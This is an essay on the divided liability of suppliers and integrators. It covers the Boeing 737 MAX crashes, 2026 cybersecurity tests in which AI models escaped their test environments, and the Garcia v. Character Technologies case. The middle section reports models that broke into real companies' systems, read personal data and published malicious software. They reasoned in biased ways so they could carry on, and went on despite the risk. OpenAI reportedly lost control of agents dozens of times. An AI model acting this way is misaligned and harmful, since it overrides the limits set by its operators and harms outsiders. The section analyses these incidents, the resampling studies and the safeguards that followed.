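
### How a repaired sensor reached Flight 610

Xtra Aerospace, a repair shop in Florida, overhauled the sensor in November 2017. The shop used a different measuring instrument from the one in the manufacturer's manual and had no written instructions for that instrument. If a technician left one switch in the wrong position, the instrument could introduce an error into the sensor and then hide that error in the final test. The local FAA office had accepted the instrument without noticing that the instructions were missing. KNKT concluded that Xtra had most likely miscalibrated the sensor.

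On 28 October 2018 an engineer in Denpasar fitted the replacement angle-of-attack sensor to the left side of the Lion Air aircraft to fix repeated faults in the captain's speed and altitude displays. On the next flight, it read about 21° higher than the right sensor. Boeing and the NTSB later showed that the prescribed installation test could detect an error of this size. The engineer had not recorded the test readings but said the sensor had passed, and the photographs offered as proof came from another aircraft. KNKT could not establish whether the engineer had performed the test properly.

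The display should then have shown the message "AOA DISAGREE", because the two angle-of-attack (AOA) sensors gave different values. Boeing's certified design included the message on every MAX. But the software, which Boeing had subcontracted, showed it only on aircraft with an optional AOA indicator, and Lion Air had not chosen that option. Neither Boeing nor the FAA noticed the error during certification. Boeing discovered it soon after the MAX entered service, decided it did not affect safety, and planned to correct it in the next display software update.

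That night's crew, flying from Denpasar to Jakarta, met the same problem that would bring down Flight 610. MCAS activated 12 times over about three minutes and 40 seconds before they stopped it by switching off the electric trim. The captain logged the faulty speed and altitude readings but not the stall warning, which had continued throughout the flight, or the moving stabiliser. The engineer in Jakarta worked on the reported faults and released the aircraft. KNKT thought that if an "AOA DISAGREE" message had appeared, the crew would probably have reported it and the engineer would then have checked the sensor.

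The next morning's crew knew nothing about MCAS. Boeing had proposed leaving it out of the flight manual and pilot training, and the FAA had agreed. The captain kept correcting the nose-down movements but did not explain the difficulty when he handed control to the first officer, who had been searching for the right checklist. The first officer's training records showed trouble with checklists and aircraft handling. He did not trim enough to counter MCAS, and the aircraft kept descending even when he was eventually pulling on the control column with 103 pounds of force.

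### The nine contributing factors

KNKT lists nine contributing factors in chronological order, without ranking them or assigning liability. The right-hand column below shows whose work each factor mainly concerns.

| Contributing factor | Whose work |
|---|---|
| Assumptions about how pilots would respond, which followed industry guidance but proved wrong | Boeing, FAA |
| An incomplete review of the combined effects in the cockpit, which made a single sensor seem acceptable | Boeing, FAA |
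| A design that let one false sensor reading trigger MCAS | Boeing |
| Manuals and training without guidance on MCAS | Boeing, FAA |
| The missing "AOA DISAGREE" message | Boeing, its software supplier |
| The sensor's wrong calibration | Xtra Aerospace |
| An installation test that did not reveal the error | Lion Air's maintenance company |
| The incomplete log entry after the previous flight | Lion Air's previous crew |
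| Alarms, radio calls and repeated activations that the crew could not manage effectively | The Flight 610 crew, Lion Air's training, MCAS |

Several companies could have helped prevent the Lion Air crash. Correct calibration would have prevented this failure, and the installation test and the cockpit message could each have revealed it. But the Ethiopian crash shows why the repair shop's mistake does not excuse the design.

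Ethiopia's final report on the crash of flight 302 gives MCAS's repeated nose-down commands, triggered by a false sensor reading, as the most probable cause (quoted in Fear of Landing's *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian flight 302*). The NTSB agreed that false readings triggered MCAS but believed that an object, most likely a bird, had broken off the sensor's vane. It also wanted the crew's handling of the emergency listed among the causes. The NTSB considered the Ethiopian finding about missing documentation misleading because Boeing had told airlines about MCAS four months before the crash.

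If the NTSB is right about the bird, two unrelated faults had the same result within five months. Better work at Xtra could have prevented only the first, but a design that compared the two sensors could have stopped MCAS from acting on either.

### Who paid and who lost a licence

In January 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the government. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA's pilot-training group about MCAS. The department agreed to defer prosecution in return for about $2.5 billion. Boeing's airline customers received $1.77 billion of this, about 70 per cent, while $500 million went to the families of those who died and $243.6 million to the government as a penalty. In 2022 Boeing paid another $200 million to settle a regulator's charge that it had misled investors, and a jury acquitted one of the two pilots.

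The department decided in 2024 that Boeing had breached the agreement. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but a federal judge rejected the deal. Under a new agreement in May 2025, Boeing committed more than $1.1 billion, including $444.5 million for the families and $455 million for its safety and compliance work, and the government dropped the prosecution. The judge dismissed the case that November, although he disagreed that dismissal served the public interest.

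After the Ethiopian crash, some families sued Boeing, Rockwell Collins and Rosemount Aerospace, which made the sensor. In November 2021 Boeing accepted liability for compensatory damages, and the families gave up their claims for punitive damages. The families could then get compensation without proving what a supplier had done wrong.

The repair shop faced a different sanction. The FAA revoked Xtra's repair certificate in October 2019, according to Insurance Journal (2019).

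Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare both sensors and to act only once each time the angle becomes too high. It also made the missing message work on every MAX, and the FAA required simulator training before pilots flew the aircraft again. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The law also gives the FAA more say over which company employees may act on the agency's behalf.

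### Did legal responsibility make Boeing check?

The battery case supports the concern that outsourcing can leave an integrator without the knowledge it needs to check its suppliers. The people who knew most about the cells worked two tiers below Boeing in the supply chain, and the companies had agreed that each would keep the intellectual property in its own work. Boeing left the auditing to Thales, which did not know what to look for. An integrator in this position can confirm that a supplier ran a particular test but may struggle to identify other tests the supplier should have run.

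Boeing would not necessarily have done better by designing the battery itself. GS Yuasa, the battery specialist, drew the same wrong conclusion from the nail test. Boeing designed MCAS in-house and made a similar mistake, relying on an assumption about the effects of a single fault without testing the worst case. The NTSB called outsourcing practical and effective when companies verify every aspect of the work.

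Boeing held design reviews, watched qualification tests, inspected a production battery and assessed the safety of both systems. But most of the checks on the battery compared it with an incomplete specification. Before either aircraft entered service, engineers could have repeated the nail test on hot, grounded batteries, and put ordinary airline pilots in a simulator with a false sensor reading and the full 2.5° of movement.

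Legal responsibility is a weak incentive when a company underestimates the danger. Boeing believed that a battery cell would almost never vent and that pilots would quickly correct MCAS, so the prospect of paying for an accident gave it little reason to investigate further. Commercial pressure also discouraged further tests on the MAX, because a finding that pilots needed simulator training would have removed one of its selling points. JURIST lists production pressures first among the five main factors in the congressional inquiry's report. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) quotes the report's criticism of "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

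Boeing employees did part of that oversight on the FAA's behalf, so it was less independent than it appeared. These employees could see Boeing's documents but were likely to share the company's assumptions. After the battery fire, the NTSB recommended that the FAA convene panels of independent experts early in the certification of new technology. Such experts could have brought knowledge of lithium-ion cells from other industries, where manufacturing defects were already known to cause cell failures.

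## The 2026 security tests in which AI models reached real systems

AI developers also bring in outside experts before they release a product, who test, among other things, how well a model can attack computer systems. In 2026, models from four developers broke into real organisations' systems during such tests. All four developers had used the same evaluation firm, Irregular, which has offices in Israel and the United States.

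The best-documented incidents involve Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and must break into another machine to find hidden information. Irregular supplied the test environment, including the fictional target companies. Anthropic supplied the models and wrote their instructions. It told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the environment had a live internet connection.

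### Four incidents in seven runs

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later Anthropic began checking its own records and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 runs. The review found three incidents involving six runs and three outside organisations.

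The review had missed some records. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, and widened the search to about 481 million transcripts of what models wrote and did. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the wider search found no further case of similar severity.

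| Model | What went wrong | Who was affected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It took a real company for the fictional target, which had almost the same name | The company and its users, whose data the model read; in one run it apparently deleted a user's account |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published harmful software in a public repository, hoping that its fictional target would install it | 15 outside systems that installed the software, probably all run by security companies; the model entered one company's database |
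| An unreleased research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours, and it went looking for a replacement | An unrelated company whose system it entered |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made its target unreachable and tried eight times to give up, but the command for ending the task did not work | An unrelated organisation, and one person whose personal information the model read |

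None of these organisations had any part in the tests. By 30 July Anthropic had made contact with two of the first three, and neither had noticed the intrusion. It has since notified everyone affected. Anthropic and Irregular describe helping them deal with the consequences but do not mention compensation.

### An assumption that neither company checked

Anthropic assumed the environment had no internet connection. Irregular assumed no real company shared its fictional company's name, because its background check had missed a little-known website.

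| Company | Checks it could have made |
|---|---|
| Both | Test every route to the internet before the first run; monitor the runs live; read more of the transcripts or network logs afterwards |
| Anthropic | Tell the model which systems were off limits; make sure that it could abandon an impossible task |
| Irregular | Compare fictional names with registered domains before each run |

Anthropic attributes the open connection to both a "misconfiguration" and a "misunderstanding" between the companies, but neither company explains what they had agreed. If Irregular had agreed to seal the environment, it departed from its specification, and the incidents were emergent failures in the loose sense. If the companies had never settled whether to seal it, each may have delivered what it intended, which is closer to the strict sense.

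Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* partly supports both readings. Irregular writes that it left internet access on unintentionally, but also that realistic tests sometimes need it. It plans to document each test's set-up and assumptions with its customers, much as carmakers and their suppliers do in a development interface agreement. OpenAI (2026) reports that its models received the same wrong information in their own tests with Irregular. Because two customers made the same mistake, it most likely came from Irregular's product or its description of that product.

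The two companies also emphasise different parts of the instructions. Irregular points out that, in the test with the name clash, the instructions included the target's internal addresses. Anthropic points out that the instructions set no limits on where else the model could look. Both can be right, and the model went beyond the addresses it was given without breaking a stated limit.

The earliest incident dates from January, so the error went unnoticed for about six months. Irregular says such behaviour occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns, and that monitoring software struggles to pick out a real attack among so many simulated ones. Anthropic's first count was six runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. Irregular's explanation is a fair excuse for missing the incidents in the logs but a poor one for missing the connection, because a test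 before the first run could have revealed it however rarely the models used it.

Live monitoring can also work. In July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran separate tests with internet access deliberately switched on, and models from OpenAI and Anthropic went beyond what AISI had authorised. OpenAI reports that AISI's monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the tests began, and that AISI contained the activity within about an hour. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts after the fact. It concedes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its earlier security work had missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all".

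### The same environment at other laboratories

Anthropic contacted Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular notified OpenAI two days later. An OpenAI model had exploited a real website whose domain matched the name of the fictional target. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that a Meta model had also compromised an outside organisation during an Irregular test. According to a news report quoted by software developer Simon Willison (2026), Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May during a test that Irregular ran.

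Irregular confirms that the name clash affected several of its customers, so models from more than one developer attacked the same real company. Opus 4.7 found user accounts there that Anthropic suspects other AI models had left behind. No developer could have worked this out from its own records. If the company sued, it would have to establish which model did what damage, using evidence spread across several laboratories and Irregular.

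### From operational failure to misaligned models

In July Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs the model during a test). It reasoned that the models had mistaken real systems for simulated ones because Anthropic had told them there was no internet. By 31 August it described a failure of operational security together with two faults in the models. On 9 September it judged the models' behaviour misaligned and said it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

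Anthropic calls the two faults biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing its task even when this could cause harm. As an example of the first, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs that the model had received during its run, one at a time. The copies judged 79 per cent of them to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion in only about 1 per cent of its actions.

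This affects how responsibility is divided, because the July explanation placed the failure at the interface, which Anthropic and Irregular shared, while the September one added a fault in a component that Anthropic alone had made. The September explanation is more credible because it would hurt Anthropic in a dispute with Irregular or a victim. Irregular, however, does not think the incident with the name clash reveals much about any particular model, because the real website was poorly protected and most leading models could have broken into it. That argument is about the models' capability and does not address Anthropic's September finding, which concerns what they were willing to do.

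### Rerunning a model with one fact changed

Much of the new evidence came from a method that Anthropic calls resampling:

1. Choose a point in the transcript, usually just before a harmful action.
2. Change one fact in what the model has seen.
3. Let the model continue from there, many times over.
4. Compare how often it takes the harmful action with how often it does so when the record is unaltered.

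Lawyers similarly ask whether harm would have happened but for a particular act. Volvo tried to answer this for the Tempe crash by simulating its brakes, but nobody could rerun the crash with the same operator and car and only one detail changed. Investigators can come close to such a rerun with an AI model.

For Opus 4.7, they started from the period when it was attacking the real company:

| Fact changed | Reruns in which the model accessed the company's system |
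|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record shows that the company has existed for years | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system forbids access | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| The operator forbids access | 0% |

Opus 4.7 already treated the company as real, so further proof made no difference. Its behavior depended on permission, so a clear limit in Anthropic's instructions would probably have prevented this incident, even with the internet connection open.

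Mythos 5 was harder to stop. Just before it committed to its plan, stronger signs of a real system raised the share of reruns in which it acknowledged that the system might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent. It still went ahead in roughly 45 per cent of reruns, about as often as before. Only a blunt statement that the system was live on the public internet ended the original plan every time. A reminder of the exercise's limits made it stop immediately in 90 per cent of reruns when given near its harmful actions, but in only 40 per cent when given three turns earlier. The original run lasted almost 1,900 actions, so the model might not have kept to a limit stated only once at the start.

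The research model provided the most reassuring evidence in July, because it stopped by itself when it recognised a real company. When Anthropic reran it from that moment, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time, so the original stop may have been largely luck.

The method is limited because the altered record still contains everything the model did earlier, so the model may simply be continuing what it had already started. In longer reruns, another Claude model has to invent the outside systems' responses, and AI graders classify most of the results. Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage.

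### Why the environment and the model were both causes

Investigators can also keep the situation the same and change the model. Anthropic built a simulated exercise with no permitted solution and, across 150 runs, counted how often each model took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82 per cent of runs, and two later models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, in 31 and 33 per cent. If these rates applied to real tests, the possible outcomes would look like this:

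| Model | Connection closed | Connection open |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | No harm to outsiders | Severe harm in 82% of runs |
| Opus 5 | No harm to outsiders | Severe harm in 31% of runs |
| Mythos 5.1 | No harm to outsiders | Severe harm in 33% of runs |

The middle column assumes that the model cannot break out of a closed environment, although OpenAI's models did so in July. On that assumption, closing the connection would have prevented all the harm. Replacing Mythos 5 with Opus 5 would have prevented about 62 per cent of it ((82 − 31) ÷ 82). The open connection and the choice of model were therefore both causes, but the percentages add up to 162, so they cannot serve as shares of the blame.

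The rates are uncertain and probably too high, because the software that ran the exercise was trying to provoke bad behaviour. In every run with severe harm, the model had correctly described its surroundings as fake in some way. Some of the later models' better results may come from recognising tests rather than from better training. Anthropic and AISI disagree about this, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

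Anthropic traced part of the model's fault to a decision by its own staff. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible and one without. It released the version without them because employees found it more usable and its safety scores were only slightly worse. Later it gave a broader set of these exercises to a copy saved midway through training. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, this copy averaged 2.8 and the released Mythos 5 averaged 4.1. Anthropic now calls leaving the exercises out a mistake. Someone suing for negligence would probably start with that decision, though Anthropic could reply that the drop in safety scores was within the normal variation between training runs.

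### Who is able to run such a test

A rerun requires the transcript, the exact model version, and the ability to change what the model has read. Anthropic has all three. Irregular has logs from its environment but does not control the models. The organisations that suffered the intrusions have neither the transcripts nor the models, and nobody outside Anthropic can rerun a research model that it never released. Anthropic did publish the Mythos 5 transcript, but the best evidence about the model's part in the harm still comes from Anthropic, which made the model and could have presented only the results that suited it.

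An outside investigator can reduce this problem. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate all four incidents. METR gets wide access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information with it. The first term was eight weeks, with an option to extend.

Access does not guarantee that METR can publish what it finds. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a review of a different subject, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could share its main conclusions and state that there were redactions. That may reassure the public, but a victim needs evidence to prove a claim in court.

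### New conditions for outside testers

Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Tests run without internet access by default, and the tester verifies this before each evaluation. The tester also has the model try to escape under close supervision, and confirms the task has a solution. Live monitoring must alert a person and end any run that goes out of bounds.

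Testers should also change the instructions from "You do not have internet access" to "You should not access the internet". The old wording presented an assumption of use to the model as a fact, so when the assumption failed, the model had false information and no rule against using the internet. The new wording still applies if someone leaves the connection open.

These duties come from commitments between companies, so the outsiders they protect probably cannot enforce them. Irregular has disabled the test with the name clash and is preparing a paper on good practice. OpenAI has promised to review how it and outside testers agree on scope, isolation and monitoring.

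### The European Commission's questions

The Commission's AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the summer's incidents, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported. The requests cover security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. The office sent them after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The office has had enforcement powers under the EU's AI Act since August.

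Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents, and some argue that its research exemption covers such tests (Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, and formal investigations could open that month, with fines of up to 3 per cent of yearly sales (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

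### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. Irregular was not involved in the attack. OpenAI ran both the models and the environment, so the state does not have to divide responsibility between two companies. Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* treats the model and the environment as parts of one decision. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

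California's complaint against OpenAI alleges that hundreds of AI agents attacked Hugging Face over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI also acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

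The state relies on its law against unfair competition and on public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights that a community shares. It wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money it obtained improperly and give up the resulting profits. It also seeks a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), and the orders would matter far more to OpenAI than the penalties. The court might count violations differently, such as by the number of people misled.

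OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It also said that it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack. The first point could help OpenAI because it suggests that the company was no more careless than its competitors, but it could also hurt, because the attack was easier to foresee if laboratories already knew of the problem before July. The timing favours OpenAI to some extent, since Anthropic found its own incidents only because OpenAI's disclosure had prompted it to look.

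## Google's liability as a supplier to Character.AI

California could sue OpenAI alone because OpenAI ran both the models and the test environment. Megan Garcia's case in Florida involved more than one company. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024, aged 14. He had used Character.AI, a service on which people talk to chatbots that play characters, for about ten months. Garcia sued the service's developer, Character Technologies, its two founders, and Google. Google neither sold nor ran the app, so one of her main arguments was that it had supplied a component.

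### Google's links to the company

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida set out Garcia's allegations. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas developed a conversational language model called LaMDA as engineers at Google. In 2021 they wanted to release it to the public, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Some employees were also concerned that users would read too much meaning into the model's words. Shazeer and De Freitas left that November and started Character Technologies. Garcia alleged that the model underlying their app "was invented and initially built at Google".

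In May 2023 Character.AI began using Google's cloud service, which supplied the specialised chips that ran its model. Google received a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. In August 2024 Google agreed to pay $2.7 billion in a deal that gave it a non-exclusive licence to the company's model. Google also rehired the founders and hired several other key employees. By the time of Conway's order, Shazeer was helping to lead work on Google's Gemini model, according to Futurism.

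The 2024 deal came five months after the death and could not have contributed to it. Garcia's claim that Google supplied a component therefore depended on the earlier technology and the cloud service.

The harm she described came from a combination of things. The model imitated people convincingly, and many characters insisted they were real. The app did not verify users' ages, and until August 2024 it was rated suitable for children 12 and over. A model that behaved the same way might have done much less harm in a service restricted to adults.

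### The component parts doctrine

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, but many courts draw on the American Law Institute's restatement of it, the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability. Section 5 deals with companies that supply components. It makes a supplier liable for harm caused by the finished product under either of two rules:

- **Defective component:** the component was itself defective, and that defect caused the harm.
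- **Integration:** the supplier substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and the product's defect caused the harm.

The integration rule suits emergent failures because it can apply even when the component is sound. In the lane-keeping example, all three suppliers' parts met their specifications, but the steering assistance still stopped too late. The defective-component rule would not make any of the suppliers liable. The integration rule might make the camera supplier liable if its engineers had helped the carmaker design the connection through the gateway, but not if they had only written the safety manual.

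A company that sells a general-purpose part and has no role in designing the finished product is therefore normally safe from liability. This is partly practical, because a maker of electric motors would otherwise have to study every machine that contained one, repeating the work of customers who know those machines better. When sound components cause harm in combination, usually only the integrator is liable.

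Even close cooperation may not count as substantial participation. In a 2006 case that Conway cites, a company had designed car seats together with the carmaker Saturn. A federal court in Florida held that this was not substantial participation in integrating the seats into the car, observing that most components are designed to work within a finished product.

### Which allegations met the test

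Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Garcia had not identified any proprietary Google part in the app and that Google had not substantially participated in any integration. Conway rejected both arguments in May 2025.

The judge first considered whether Google had supplied a component at all. It would not have done so if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to LaMDA that Google had made public. She compared this with an earlier case in which a generic drug company copied the original manufacturers' label, which did not make those manufacturers suppliers of a component. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's development, and the judge found this sufficient to allege that Google had supplied a component.

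On the question of participation, Conway relied on the allegations about Google's cloud service. Garcia alleged that the service was necessary to build and maintain the app, and that without Google's chips the app "wouldn't be a product". She also alleged that the model was defective once it was part of the app, because its human-like character led Sewell to read too much meaning into what it wrote.

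The reasoning about participation is the weakest part of the order. Chips make a product possible, but Garcia's complaints about the design concerned human mannerisms, missing age checks, and the lack of ways to report problems or exclude indecent content. In discussing integration, Conway does not identify any role Google played in those choices. An electricity company also supplies something the app could not run without, but nobody would say it helped design the app. Conway did distinguish the car-seat case, so she seems to have considered the overall extent of Google's alleged involvement unusual.

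The doctrine also requires a product, and courts generally do not treat words or ideas as products. Conway therefore let Garcia bring product liability claims over the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, but not over the ideas expressed in its conversations.

Conway allowed a separate claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. Aiding and abetting requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help, and routine business services do not count as substantial help. Conway thought Google's internal research on LaMDA's dangers could support an inference that it knew of the wrongdoing. She also accepted, for the purposes of the motion, that Google had tailored its services to Character Technologies' needs. Knowledge mattered for Mobileye too, because its defence weakened once it knew that Tesla was ignoring its condition about drivers' hands.

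Conway also allowed claims for product liability, negligence, failure to warn, deceptive trade practices, unjust enrichment and wrongful death to proceed. She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, and removed Alphabet, Google's parent company, from the case at Garcia's request.

### What a motion to dismiss can decide

A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides whether they would support a legal claim. Conway heard no witnesses and made no findings of fact, including on whether Google had supplied a component or whether the app had caused Sewell's death.

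Some lawyers' summaries of the order overstate what Conway decided. Edwards, Saxon and Harmon (2025), in *Is an AI Chatbot a "Product"?*, write that Google "substantially participated" in the integration, but Conway held only that the allegations supported that theory. Tech Justice Law, which represents the family, writes in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders* that Conway concluded that chatbot output lacks the human intent needed for protected speech. She wrote only that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech at that stage, so the defendants could argue the point again.

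Google disputed the allegations. Its spokesperson said that Google "did not create, design, or manage" the app "or any component part of it", as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. At a trial, Garcia would have needed evidence of what technology moved from Google to Character.AI and who decided how to use it.

The law professor Eric Goldman criticizes almost the whole order in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. Goldman worries that its reasoning could make any company that offers a language model strictly liable for whatever others build with it. Model developers might then stop letting outsiders adapt their models and sell only their own products, which would concentrate the industry further. Goldman raises this as a question, and admits to lacking the product liability expertise to know how novel the order is.

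The order is narrower than that. It did not count publicly available technology as a component, and Conway left the precedent on car seats in place. But Goldman is right that the result could have changed once Google presented evidence. For example, Google or Character Technologies might have dealt with the 2021 concerns before the app came out, which would undermine the claim that Google knew the product was defective.

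Goldman also thinks there is no real line between an app's design and its ideas, because nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does. The characters' human mannerisms are hard to classify because they are a design choice that users encounter only as words. Age checks are easier to separate from what a character writes.

In January 2026, before any court had decided these questions, the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, along with families who had brought similar cases in other states. They did not disclose the terms, including how much Google paid, if anything, and how the defendants divided the cost. The order is a single trial judge's view of one set of allegations, and other courts do not have to follow it.

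### What Character.AI's bankruptcy left for claimants

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. It had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026). Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026) reports that legal costs contributed but that, by the company's own account, the business was unsustainable even without them.

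The bankruptcy filing automatically freezes lawsuits against the company, though not usually against its suppliers. The company also asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to the court notice in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). A buyer on those terms generally does not take on existing injury claims, so claimants must seek payment from the sale proceeds.

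Some suppliers may be paid while injured users wait. *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company asked to pay up to $2.5 million to vendors that store its data and run its platform, including for bills from before the filing, because it could not replace them. Such requests are common, since a platform that stops running is worth little to a buyer.

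In early December a company called Smirks and Pangs won the auction for the platform with a bid of over $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The bid includes $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney is to pay $20 million for a licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property and for certain legal claims that Character.AI holds. The court scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December.

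The sales could still face legal obstacles. State attorneys general have asked how the company built its models. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) argues that the court should pause the sale of the models and data until it has an answer, because the company may have had no right to some of the underlying data.

If Disney pays entirely in cash, the two sales would bring in $44.7 million. That is about 89 cents for each dollar of a $50 million debt, and the actual debt is higher. The proceeds go first to lawyers' fees, other bankruptcy costs and debts secured on the company's assets. Any damages that courts have yet to assess would add to the claims on what remains.

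A claim against a solvent supplier becomes valuable when the integrator is bankrupt. Suppose a court assesses an injury at $10 million, and the integrator can pay 20 cents per dollar. If no supplier is liable, the victim collects $2 million. If the court holds a supplier 30 per cent responsible under several liability, the rule that Florida applied in *Benavides*, the supplier pays $3 million and the integrator pays $1.4 million of its $7 million share, so the victim collects $4.4 million. Under joint and several liability, the victim would collect the full $10 million.

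In this example, successfully suing Google in Florida might therefore have more than doubled what a victim collected, yet left over half the loss unpaid. If the supplier had sold a sound component and taken no part in the design, the victim would collect nothing from it under the component parts doctrine. Liability under that doctrine depends on what the supplier did, regardless of whether the integrator is bankrupt.

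### An ordinary supplier of a model over the internet

Most companies that build on someone else's model, including the mattress shop, have no such history with its developer. They use the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send it text and receive its replies.

Suppose a customer asks the shop's agent whether she can use an electric underblanket. The search tool finds a passage that recommends underblankets but misses the next one, which warns against using them on foam mattresses. The model repeats the recommendation accurately, in two sentences and without a link. Her foam mattress overheats and burns her. (The injury matters because product liability does not generally cover a purely financial loss such as the $900 refund.)

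The result depends on what the model developer did besides supplying the model:

| Question | The developer offers every customer the same API | The developer's engineers also help design the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Was the model itself defective? | Probably not; it accurately repeated the text it received | Probably not |
| Did the developer substantially participate in the integration? | No | Probably, if they wrote the two-sentence rule or decided to leave out the link |
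| Did the integration make the agent defective and cause the burn? | Probably | Probably |
| Is the developer liable under section 5? | Probably not | Probably |

Garcia's allegations about Google are closer to the right-hand column because she described technology that came from inside Google and a service tailored to one customer. Many arrangements fall between the columns. For instance, a developer might adapt its model to the shop's documents without seeing the instructions the consultancy wrote.

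If the shop's customer complained only that the answer was wrong, the developer and the shop could also reply that information is not a product. Under Conway's approach, she would have a stronger claim if she challenged the design that hid the warning.

One part of the order should still worry ordinary API suppliers. They run the model on their own chips, and the customer's product would stop working without them. If supplying those chips were enough to count as substantial participation, the left-hand and right-hand columns would have the same answer, and Goldman's fear would come true. The more natural reading is that it isn't enough, since the car-seat maker escaped liability even though Saturn could hardly have sold a car without seats.

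### Can helping with safety increase a supplier's liability?

The integration rule gives model developers a reason to avoid helping customers make their products safer. A developer that reviews a customer's design, suggests age checks and tests the finished product participates more than one that only sends a link to its documentation, so it is easier to sue if something still goes wrong.

Suppose an app has a 1 per cent chance of causing one $10 million injury, and the developer's help would cut that chance to 0.2 per cent. Suppose also that helping would make the developer responsible for 30 per cent of any damages, again under several liability.

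| | Developer stays away | Developer helps |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from the injury | $100,000 | $20,000 |
| Integrator's expected payment | $100,000 | $14,000 |
| Developer's expected payment | $0 | $6,000 |

Helping prevents $80,000 of expected harm, yet it costs the developer $6,000 even before it has paid its engineers.

One reply is that the law does not treat all help as participation. The Restatement's commentary does not count technical advice about a component as participation if the supplier does nothing more, and the court in the car-seat case went further, excusing joint design of the component itself. A developer can therefore publish warnings, explain its model's weaknesses and answer a customer's questions with little legal risk. But the help that best prevents emergent failures often goes beyond advice. Somebody has to examine the search tool, the instructions and the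 model together, and a developer that does this and then proposes changes is starting to design the product.

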